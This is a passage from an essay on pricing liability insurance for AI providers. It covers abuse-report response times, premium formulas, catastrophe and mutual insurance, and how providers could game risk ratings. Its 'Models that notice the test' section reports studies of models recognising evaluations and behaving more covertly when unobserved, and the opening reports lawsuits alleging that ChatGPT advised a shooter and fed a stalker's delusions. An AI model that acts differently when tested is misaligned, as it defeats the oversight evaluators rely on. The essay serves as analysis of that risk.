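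*B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy". That will be hard to prove, because police already knew the family, had visited the home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A call about plans for violence might have prompted them to do more, or only to visit again. The case also concerns advice that the chatbot itself gave the shooter, which *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) describes.

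In another suit, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who stalked her. According to her complaint, an automated system closed his account in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, and an employee restored it the next day. She reported him in November. She says OpenAI replied that her report was serious, but she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January. If her account is accurate, OpenAI detected the activity and acknowledged her report but failed at triage.

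These may not be isolated cases. By May 2026, OpenAI employees had warned internally about failures to alert the police when users described violent plans, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can check how often such failures happen. OpenAI reports that it received ten emergency requests for user data from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, but these figures omit cases in which OpenAI itself contacted the police.

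A published number of referrals to the police would help an insurer, but a high number wouldn't necessarily be good. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 users a year for violent talk, and five of them would go on to attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 would give the police 2,000 reports for every attacker, many of them about novelists or people in distress. Reporting only the 100 most alarming users might catch three of the five. An insurer would also want to know how many referrals led the police to act, and how many attackers the provider had flagged but not reported.

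### How knowledge changes who pays

A provider that knew about a danger and did nothing is easier to sue than one that didn't know. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a dated report in the provider's files is strong evidence of that. Under EU law, companies that host other people's content lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal material and don't act quickly, and a sufficiently precise notice counts as knowledge. Whether that protection covers a chatbot's own answers is unsettled.

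Response time can therefore affect a provider's claims much more than it affects total harm. Imagine a scam that costs victims $10,000 a day, which someone reports on the tenth day. Suppose courts make the provider pay 2% of the harm before the report and 20% of the harm after it:

| | Provider acts after 1 day | Provider acts after 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the report | $100,000 | $100,000 |
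| Harm after the report | $10,000 | $420,000 |
| Total harm | $110,000 | $520,000 |
| Provider pays | $4,000 | $86,000 |

Waiting six weeks multiplies the total harm by 4.7 but the provider's bill by 21.5. The percentages are invented, and no court has settled what they should be. If the Tumbler Ridge suits succeed, the second percentage could be high, and response time would then become one of the better predictors of what an insurer has to pay.

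### What phishing takedowns show about speed

No published study seems to link AI providers' response times to losses. The closest measurements concern phishing sites, which cause harm until they are removed. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton monitored phishing sites in early 2007 and found that ordinary ones lasted about 62 hours on average, although half were gone within about 20. From visitor logs left open on some sites, they estimated that a site had roughly 18 victims if it was gone within a day of the first report, and about 8 more for each further day, or about 30 for a site that lasted 62 hours.

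Their results also show why a median is a poor measure for an insurer. The average was three times the median because a minority of sites stayed up for a long time, and people kept falling victim to them. If the slowest tenth had stayed up another month, the median wouldn't have changed. A provider's average response time, or the time within which it handles 95% of serious reports, would track losses better than the median times that OpenAI publishes.

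Later work found that many victims visit phishing pages too early for a takedown to help. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) traced visits to these pages and found that an average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organizations took about nine hours to detect it, so even an instant response to detection would have missed the earliest victims. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach full effect. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, so which reports a provider handles first probably matters more than how quickly it handles the average one.

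Sharing reports can help companies stop abuse much sooner. In a later study, Moore and Clayton found that phishing sites known to the targeted bank's takedown contractor lasted about four hours on average, compared with more than 100 hours for sites that only other companies had found. Some of the missed sites may have been harder to remove anyway, but the contractor couldn't act on sites it didn't know about. The finding is relevant to AI because threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and offenders may use different models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). If a provider bans a fraud ring without telling other companies, they have to find it themselves.

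### Whether notices speed up cleanup

The best evidence that a report itself makes a difference comes from a 2011 experiment in which Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore randomly chose which malware-spreading websites to report to their owners and hosting companies. Some notices described the infection in detail and others gave only minimal information.

| | Cleaned within 1 day | Cleaned within 16 days |
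|---|---|---|
| Detailed notice | 32% | 62% |
| No notice | 13% | 45% |

Minimal notices were about as effective as no notice. The sites that got notices were chosen at random, so the faster cleanup after detailed notices is good evidence that the notices caused it. This also suggests that a provider's reporting form matters. A form that asks for the conversation, the date and the account involved should produce reports staff can act on, while one with only a "harmful" button may not.

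A much larger study at Google reached a similar conclusion with a weaker design. Frank Li and colleagues (2016) examined about 761,000 cases of hijacked websites and found that contacting the owner directly raised the chance of cleanup by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. However, Google could email only owners who had registered with it, who may have been more attentive than other owners. About 12% of the cleaned sites were hijacked again within 30 days. AI providers don't publish a comparable figure for how often banned users return, as the user in the Tumbler Ridge case did with a second account.

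All of this research concerns harm from cases that somebody has already discovered. The study of domain registrars found little sign that a slow response also attracts more offenders.

### What an insurer could measure and charge for

Counts of reports are nearly useless for comparing providers. If provider A receives 10,000 reports and acts on 2,000, while B receives 1,000 and acts on 800, B may be more diligent, or its reporting form may be so hard to find that only the most determined people use it. A's extra reports could be complaints about rude answers or evidence of widespread fraud. A provider that finds most abuse itself also leaves less for others to report.

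An insurer could avoid these problems by sending test reports itself. With the providers' consent, it would prepare the same set of test accounts and reports for each provider, covering several kinds of misuse and levels of urgency, and record how many reports got an answer, how many led to action and how long that took. If one provider acts on 90% of serious reports and another on 70%, about 62 reports to each would detect the difference under the usual statistical standard. The staff who handle the reports must not know which are tests, because they would handle those more carefully than real ones.

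Even an accurate measure of speed would justify only a modest discount on the total premium. Moore and Clayton estimate that removing a phishing site after one day instead of 62 hours cut the number of victims from about 30 to 18, or 40%. Suppose a fifth of a provider's misuse losses come from campaigns that someone reports while they are still running, and a ban ends the provider's part in them. The same improvement would then lower its losses by 8%, giving a relativity of 0.92. If half of the banned groups did equally well with another company's model, society would save only 4% of those losses.

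## Combining the features into a premium

Besides setting a discount for answering abuse reports quickly, an insurer has to decide how much identity checks, the form of release and test results should affect the premium, and how to combine them all. Hardly any insurer does this today. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, most technology companies can buy ordinary professional liability cover with a clause on AI added. The price depends on revenue, headcount, line of business and past claims, as it would for a payroll software company.

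A few specialists look at the AI itself. Munich Re has insured the accuracy of models since 2018. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system and certifies it before offering cover. Testudo starts from lawsuits instead. Together these companies collect very little premium.

Panos Leledakis of the IFA Academy told Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, that other insurers are considering whether a company has rules for using AI, controls access to data and trains its staff to recognize misuse. He could not confirm that any of these is a standard criterion yet. The answers would help predict whether a company will be deceived by a deepfake, but not whether its own model will produce one.

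Joerg Proeve, a consultant, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that he has seen no public demonstration that an AI test score tracks losses well enough to set a price. Armilla and AIUC both test systems and offer insurance for them, so their scores are not independent. An insurer may also face a claim itself if it finds a weakness and doesn't act on it, which gives it a reason not to look. Proeve thinks outsiders can learn little by scanning an AI system, which is true of an agent working inside a company, but anyone with an account can test a provider's public model.

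### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that would use much more information:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)*

Insurers could estimate severity from their own claims, similar incidents that didn't involve AI, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find the worst it will do.

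Trout and colleagues would estimate probability, which here means frequency, by running the system through realistic work and counting its failures. This method suits accidents better than misuse, because misuse depends on how often people attack the system and how often the attacks succeed. For misuse, the share of red-team attacks that succeed should therefore affect the estimate of probability as well as severity.

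Revenue is the usual proxy for exposure, but Trout and colleagues would prefer a direct count of API calls or tokens. The provider could report this count automatically, much as a device in a car records driving. Basing premiums on it would stop light users from subsidizing heavy ones.

System specifications cover the features that earn discounts or surcharges. Trout and colleagues would give a larger discount for defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) that keep outside data separate from the user's commands by design than for those that only try to recognize an attack. Sector matters because a mistake by an agent at a brokerage usually costs more than one in a warehouse. For misuse, the kind of product may matter more, since an image generator and a coding assistant attract different offenders.

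The accumulation loading covers the risk that many policyholders suffer losses together. The formula then divides by one minus the profit margin, which is 0.9 for a 10% margin. It omits the insurer's expenses, which a real premium also has to cover.

It also makes double counting easy. If testers measure the probability of an incident with a provider's filters switched on, the result already reflects the filters, so a further discount for having them would reward the provider twice.

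### From the formula to a rating plan

An insurer turns a formula like this into a rating plan, which is a base rate per unit of exposure and a list of relativities. Insurers normally estimate both with a regression on past claims:

*ln(expected claims) = ln(exposure) + b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ*

Nosyk and colleagues fitted this kind of model to phishing domains, but theirs did not include exposure. The base rate is e^b₀, and each coefficient gives a relativity as before. The model predicts the number of claims. To estimate total losses, the insurer either fits a second model to claim size or multiplies the predicted number by an average cost per claim.

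A car insurer has enough claims to estimate dozens of relativities this way. An insurer of AI providers needs a rule for how far to trust a handful. Actuaries call the weight they give to claims experience its credibility. Under a common standard, experience gets full weight when the number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. If claims are independent, a count that averages *n* has a standard deviation of about √*n*, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. Full weight therefore requires

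*n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims*

With fewer claims, the weight is the square root of their share of 1,082. Thirty claims get √(30 / 1,082), or about 17%.

Suppose the base rate predicts 50 claims from accounts with identity checks, and only 30 occur. The claims suggest a relativity of 0.6. If experts or test results suggest 0.9, the insurer combines the two:

*0.17 × 0.6 + 0.83 × 0.9 = 0.85*

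Giving the experts 83% of the weight makes sense only if they are very accurate, and the 1,082 standard takes no account of that. Another method, which the actuary Hans Bühlmann developed, does. For claim counts, it gives experience a weight of

*n / (n + 1/v²)*

where *n* is the expected number of claims and *v* is the typical error in the experts' estimate, as a fraction of that estimate. With 30 claims, the weight is 17% only if the experts are typically within about 8% of the truth. If they are typically off by 50%, the weight is 30 / (30 + 4), or 88%, and the relativity falls below 0.65. The cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed so widely that 50% looks more realistic than 8%. Even 30 claims may therefore deserve most of the weight, as long as they are independent and come from systems like the current ones.

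### Pricing two providers

Two invented providers show how the whole calculation works. Both offer only hosted access, so the form of release doesn't affect their relative prices. The base rate is the 2.5 cents per user that the imaginary provider in the first section expected to pay for misuse. The relativities are invented except for 0.92, which is the earlier estimate for a fast response to abuse reports.

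| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 4 million |
| Expected loss at the base rate | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Capability of the model | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Safeguard tests | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Identity checks | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Response to abuse reports | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| All four relativities multiplied | 0.876 | 1.294 |
| Expected loss | $218,960 | $129,360 |
| With an accumulation loading of 1.25 | $273,700 | $161,700 |
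| Premium, with 30% for expenses and profit | $391,000 | $231,000 |
| Premium per user | 3.9 cents | 5.8 cents |

Expected claims are 56% of each premium. Insurers call this share the loss ratio, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives 40–60% as the usual target.

B pays 48% more per user than A, although its model is less capable. That ranking could reverse if the safeguard relativities are wrong. If A's should be 0.35 instead of 0.70, its premium should be $195,500. If it should be 1.40, the premium should be $782,000, or 7.8 cents per user, which is more than B pays. If safeguard test scores don't predict losses, both providers should get a relativity of 1.00, and A would pay 5.6 cents per user and B 4.1 cents.

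Errors in several relativities compound, as they did in the ransomware example. If each of the four could independently be off by a factor of two, A's premium could reasonably be anywhere from $98,000 to $1.6 million.

Multiplying relativities also goes wrong when features tend to occur together. Suppose careful providers all have identity checks, strong filters and fast responses, other providers have none, and careful providers' losses are 30% lower. An insurer that studied each feature separately would find a relativity of 0.70 for each. Multiplying them gives 0.343, so the insurer would expect $34,300 in losses from a careful provider whose true expected loss is $70,000. A regression that includes all three features can avoid this, but only if enough providers have some of the features without the others. Otherwise the insurer should treat the three as one feature and give one discount.

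The effect of one feature can also depend on another. For example, the value of an identity check depends on how quickly the provider bans offenders, so A's relativity of 0.85 might be wrong for B even if B adopted the same check.

### How large safety discounts are elsewhere

Insurers in other industries adjust premiums for safety by less than this example does. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security (a relativity of 0.75), and that nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40% because of engineers' safety reports (a relativity of about 0.60). In the example, A's safeguard relativity is half of B's, and an insurer with no claims data would have trouble justifying such a large gap.

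American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants and set a rating factor for each one. According to Trout, this factor correlates with reports by the government's nuclear regulator and with an industry safety index. That is good evidence that the inspectors measure something real, but these are all safety assessments, and there have been too few nuclear accidents to compare the factor with losses.

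Fire insurance shows how to combine many features without a regression. The Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the AI exclusions, scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 points on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply. Insurers charge less in communities with better scores. The office separately scores how well communities adopt and enforce building codes, using more than 1,200 data points. Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and management.

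The evidence cited for the fire and building schedules is a finding that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 it costs. That finding supports adopting the codes, but it doesn't show that a community's points predict its losses. For AI, an insurer could start with points based on expert judgment and revise them as claims arrived. The insurer would still need those claims to learn whether ten points should change the premium by 5% or 25%.

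### Rare catastrophes

Ordinary misuse may be a small part of what an insurer should charge. Suppose provider A also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay $10 billion for a catastrophe. That adds $10 million a year to its expected loss, about 46 times the $218,960 for everything else. The relativities for fraud would then affect about 2% of the total expected loss.

An insurer can't tell from claims whether the one-in-1,000 figure is right. Ten providers with that risk have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. If the true risk were ten times as high, they would still have a 37% chance, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against the higher figure. That higher risk would raise the expected loss to $100 million a year.

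Insurers of rare disasters therefore model causes instead of counting claims, and Trout finds that their record is mixed. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core once in 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers' figure may have been more accurate partly because they charged cautiously.

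Insurers priced terrorism much worse. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered it at no extra cost, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport afterward paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophes reasonably well once they know to look for them, but badly when one surprises them.

Hypothetical scenarios may help insurers price catastrophes that have not yet happened. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the US Treasury describes a detailed terrorism scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate their losses from it. A regulator could do the same with a cyberattack or a biological attack that used AI. This would improve estimates of severity, but insurers would still have to guess the probability.

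Their guesses are likely to produce high prices. Trout expects insurers to charge about 6–10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber policies. At 8%, a $500 million policy would cost $40 million a year. If half of that were for expected claims, the insurer would be assuming a total loss once every 25 years. Trout thinks insurers would probably not offer cover for amounts well above $500 million.

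### When many policyholders lose at once

Accumulation risk can raise the price even when expected losses stay the same. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies that build products on one model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million misuse claim. The expected total is $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, $4 million will cover them in at least 199 years out of 200. If one jailbreak would hit all 100 companies together, the insurer needs $100 million for the same protection.

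Premiums for expected claims supply the first $1 million, and investors have to put up the rest. If they want a return of 8% a year, the cost is $240,000 when claims are independent and $7.92 million when they have a common cause. The accumulation loading is therefore 1.24 in the first case and 8.9 in the second. The loading of 1.25 for providers A and B makes sense only if their losses are nearly independent.

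Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is still low, or that insurers can manage it through exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly. They advise insurers of companies that deploy AI to exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model. Insurers need technical logs to apply this exclusion, because a loss may come from either the model or the way the company set it up. The exclusion also wouldn't help an insurer of the model's developer, for whom these losses are the main risk.

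The policy also has to define what counts as one event. Suppose a jailbreak leads to 500 frauds that cost the provider $50,000 each, or $25 million in total, and the policy pays up to $10 million per event after the provider has paid the first $100,000. The insurer pays nothing if each fraud counts as a separate event, because each loss is below $100,000, but it pays $10 million if the jailbreak counts as a single event. Insurers fought over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

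### A mutual owned by AI developers

If ordinary insurers won't cover catastrophes, the developers could insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. All three authors work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

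The nuclear industry is their main precedent. Its mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts that when a power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Few outside insurers could put that much pressure on a customer.

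US law also divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the whole nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A similar arrangement for AI might make developers watch each other more closely. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make the other leading developers pay when one of them causes harm it can't afford to pay for, and suggests that they might respond by forming mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have.

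The layers may be harder to build for AI. A handful of developers would have to share a $13 billion bill, and a jailbreak that worked on several of their models could leave them all owing money at once. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which could bring in more capital from investors who agree to lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. But Trout and colleagues note that these bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, and that investors won't buy them until somebody has assessed the risk.

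### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. An insurer makes customers safer only if its discounts, inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout reviews evidence from several industries and finds both outcomes. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against rare disasters, such as leaks from underground fuel tanks, seems to have reduced them, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it.

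Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of cyber insurers have loss ratios averaging 29% below the market's. They attribute the gap partly to better security requirements and advice. But they choose the best quarter by its loss ratios, so it would look better than average even if the differences were due to luck. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may have slowed the rise, or insurers may have accepted the more careful businesses.

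Trout expects the best results when a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, covers a few large customers against catastrophes and faces little competition. If an insurer with many competitors pays for safety research, the customers who benefit from it can leave for a cheaper rival. The insurer that most underestimates a risk also tends to offer the lowest price. In a new market, some insurers may deliberately underprice to win customers and collect claims data. So having to pay the claims isn't enough to make insurers price accurately, contrary to the argument in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

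Trout therefore wants governments to require insurance, but warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If it covered many companies for about $100 million each and allowed exclusions, insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would require only the leading developers to buy cover of at least about $2 billion against named catastrophes, and forbid them from insuring themselves this way. If the developers didn't form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies form a pool like ANI.

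Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, as they have struggled with cyber risk. Trout accepts much of this but replies that crude premiums still help, and that insurers can refuse to cover companies without certain safeguards. A mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members to judge the risk better. But those members would also want low premiums, so they might judge each other too leniently.

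Misuse is harder to insure well than accidents. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite as a model a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. But criminals, unlike fires, look for easier targets, which is one reason Trout expects insurers to face extra difficulties with deliberate harm. A mutual of AI developers would bear the losses when offenders moved from one member to another, so it would have a reason to prevent them. It would not have that reason when offenders moved to an open-weight model from a developer outside the mutual.

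The law could also leave a mutual with little to insure. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) note in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that it is an open question whether developers are liable for misuse at all. If courts held only the terrorist responsible for an attack planned with a developer's model, a mutual covering developers' liability would pay the victims nothing, and its members would save nothing on claims by preventing the next attack.

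## How providers could game a risk rating

A provider can lower its premium, whoever sets it, by becoming safer or by only appearing safer, and the second is often cheaper. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later made the point more general, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

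In a hypothetical group of 100 companies with products built on AI models, half are careful and have expected losses of $50,000 a year each, and half are careless and have expected losses of $150,000. Of these, 45 careful companies and 5 careless ones have a written policy against misuse. Companies with a policy therefore average $60,000 in expected losses, and those without one average $140,000. If an insurer charges these averages as premiums, a careless company can save $80,000 a year by writing a policy, which might cost it $5,000. Once all 100 companies have a policy, the insurer collects $6 million to cover $10 million of losses and can no longer use the policy to identify the careful companies.

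The policy predicted losses only because, before the discount, careless companies had no reason to write one. The $80,000 discount could have stayed in place for a feature that would cost these companies $100,000 a year to imitate, because imitating it would cost more than they saved.

### False answers

The easiest way for a provider to get credit for a feature it lacks is to claim it on the application form. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019) interviewed nine British underwriters for *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*. Eight relied on forms that applicants fill in, three used external audits, and one used on-site audits.

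Panda and colleagues modeled an insurer that checks the answers only after a breach, which saves it from auditing customers who never make a claim. If the audit shows that the customer lied about a control, the insurer refuses to pay. An audit is therefore worthwhile when

*share of claims from liars × loss > cost of the audit*

Researchers used $170,000 as the loss from a typical data breach and found audit prices from $5,000 to $100,000. At those prices, a $5,000 audit pays for itself if more than 2.9% of claims come from customers who lied about having the security control that earns a discount, while a $100,000 audit does so only if more than 59% do. If audits wouldn't pay for themselves even when every customer without the control lied, the insurer never audits, and all of those customers take the discount.

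When audits are worthwhile, the insurer still shouldn't audit every claim, because nobody would then lie and the audits would be wasted money. It needs to audit just enough claims, chosen at random, to remove the gain from lying:

*share of claims audited × yearly chance of a breach × loss = discount*

One insurer's filing gave a premium of $3,630 and discounts of up to 25%, or about $908. If the chance of a breach is 1.5%, the insurer has to audit 36% of claims from customers with the full discount to deter them from lying about their controls. For a 5% discount, auditing 7% is enough. Larger discounts give customers more reason to adopt a control but also more reason to lie about having it. Fewer audits would be enough to deter customers who especially fear a large uninsured loss.

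The model probably undervalues auditing, because it ignores the fact that customers who suffer a breach are more likely to have lied about their security. Suppose 100 customers take a discount for having a firewall, and 10 of them are lying. Panda and colleagues assume that a firewall cuts the risk of a breach by 80%. The 90 honest customers would then have as many breaches as 18 unprotected ones, so the liars would account for 10 of every 28 claims, or 36%. A $50,000 audit saves the insurer money if more than 29% of claimants lied, so auditing would be worthwhile here. Under the model, the insurer would not audit, because only 10% of all customers lied.

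An AI provider might similarly claim to check the identity of every API customer. In the earlier pricing example, provider A's discount for identity checks was worth $69,000 a year, and its expected claims without the checks would be about $257,600. Auditing 27% of claims, and refusing to pay if the provider had lied, would remove the gain from lying. But refusing to pay a liability claim could leave a fraud victim with nothing if the provider has no money. The insurer could instead pay the victim and recover the money from the provider. It could also open test accounts before the policy starts, which would expose many false answers for a few dollars each.

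Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Such a report could show whether the promised controls were working at the time of the loss. It would be less useful against answers that are true but misleading, such as a company saying it uses multi-factor authentication when only a few of its systems have it.

### Strengthening only the tested side

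A company can game a rating without lying. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had all earned "good" ratings in the same test on the driver's side. On the passenger's side, one performed at the "good" level, three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's. With the bumper covers off, only two of the seven looked different on the two sides. Two others looked symmetrical but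 still did much worse on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would have missed the problem in those two.

Because every car has a driver, IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that got improvements onto the road faster, so they hadn't cheated by doing so. The improvements also saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated "good" were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor", after adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and differences between drivers. A rating can therefore keep some predictive value even when manufacturers design for it.

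IIHS responded by testing the passenger side too. It made a decent result on that side a condition of its top award for 2018, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned "good" (IIHS 2017). By 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned "good" on both sides. That is excellent for passengers, but an insurer can't use a rating to charge more for one new car than another if they all have the same rating.

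An AI provider could strengthen its filters against the requests in well-known tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten safety filters all did worse on new prompts than on public test prompts. The top scorer fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The new prompts may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that developers had trained on the public ones.

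A provider may also be able to improve its rating by choosing which safety benchmark to report. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on math problems looked safer than the original on one safety benchmark and less safe on another. A provider could publish only the favorable result without lying.

A provider can also test many versions and publish only the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If ten versions of a filter are equally good, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. An insurer can avoid this by choosing the tests itself and running them on the version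 that customers use.

### Models that notice the test

An AI model may itself behave differently during a test, even if nobody at the provider intends it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

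This measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it behaves differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) makes the same distinction for open models, and also examines whether they recognize a test or just react to its format. There is some evidence that recognizing a test changes behavior. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, a testing organization, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behavior, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it.

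A model could refuse a tester's harmful request but grant the same request from a criminal, which is the danger for misuse. Li and colleagues' results don't establish that models can do this, because most of their real conversations were ordinary chats and coding sessions. It is easier to tell a test from an ordinary chat than to tell a tester posing as a fraudster from a real one. Identity checks and separate filters don't depend on what the model infers about its user. Still, testers should use accounts with a normal history and mix harmful requests with everyday ones, as a real offender might.

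Keeping test questions secret helps prevent providers from training for them, but it can also introduce errors. To explore this, Dave and colleagues simulated six providers that divide their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds, while 51 groups of consumers choose among them. Each provider has a numerical level for each of six abilities, and each benchmark weights those abilities differently. The private benchmarks use somewhat different weights from the public ones.

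Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning, whose private version gave less weight to knowledge and more to general reasoning. The simulated providers were stronger at general reasoning, so their scores rose even though users were no better served.

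Dave and colleagues write that the simulation "predicts no real market". They chose the weights, which partly determine which gaps widen, so the result is a hypothesis for an insurer to check. If a secret test of fraud safeguards happened to include many malware requests, which a provider's filters block well, the provider could get a better score without preventing any more fraud.

### Choosing a lenient assessor

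A good test is of little use if the tester wants to please the provider. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 plants.

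Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and other particles, but independent engineers who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of a proper one, so some auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in a reformed system with four changes:

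- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

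False reports that a plant met a pollution standard became about 80% rarer. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from selecting more honest people. But false reporting did not disappear, as the share of dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) shows:

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
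|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed.

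Trout and colleagues recommend accreditation programs for outside auditors of AI systems. Gujarat already had similar rules for its plant auditors, who needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. These rules did little while the plants still chose and paid the auditors. An AI insurer should therefore choose the assessor, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

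Rewarding assessors for accuracy would be harder for AI, because two honest testers may find different jailbreaks. To check accuracy, the insurer could have the provider weaken one filter in a test copy of its product, without telling the assessor, and see whether the assessor finds the weakness. Random assignment requires several qualified assessors, and there may be few for specialized work such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons.

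Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that takes fees from providers. Market concentration rose in one version of the simulation and fell in another. Neither effect was statistically clear, and the second version had only two pairs of runs, so the simulation is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

### When the worst companies want the certificate

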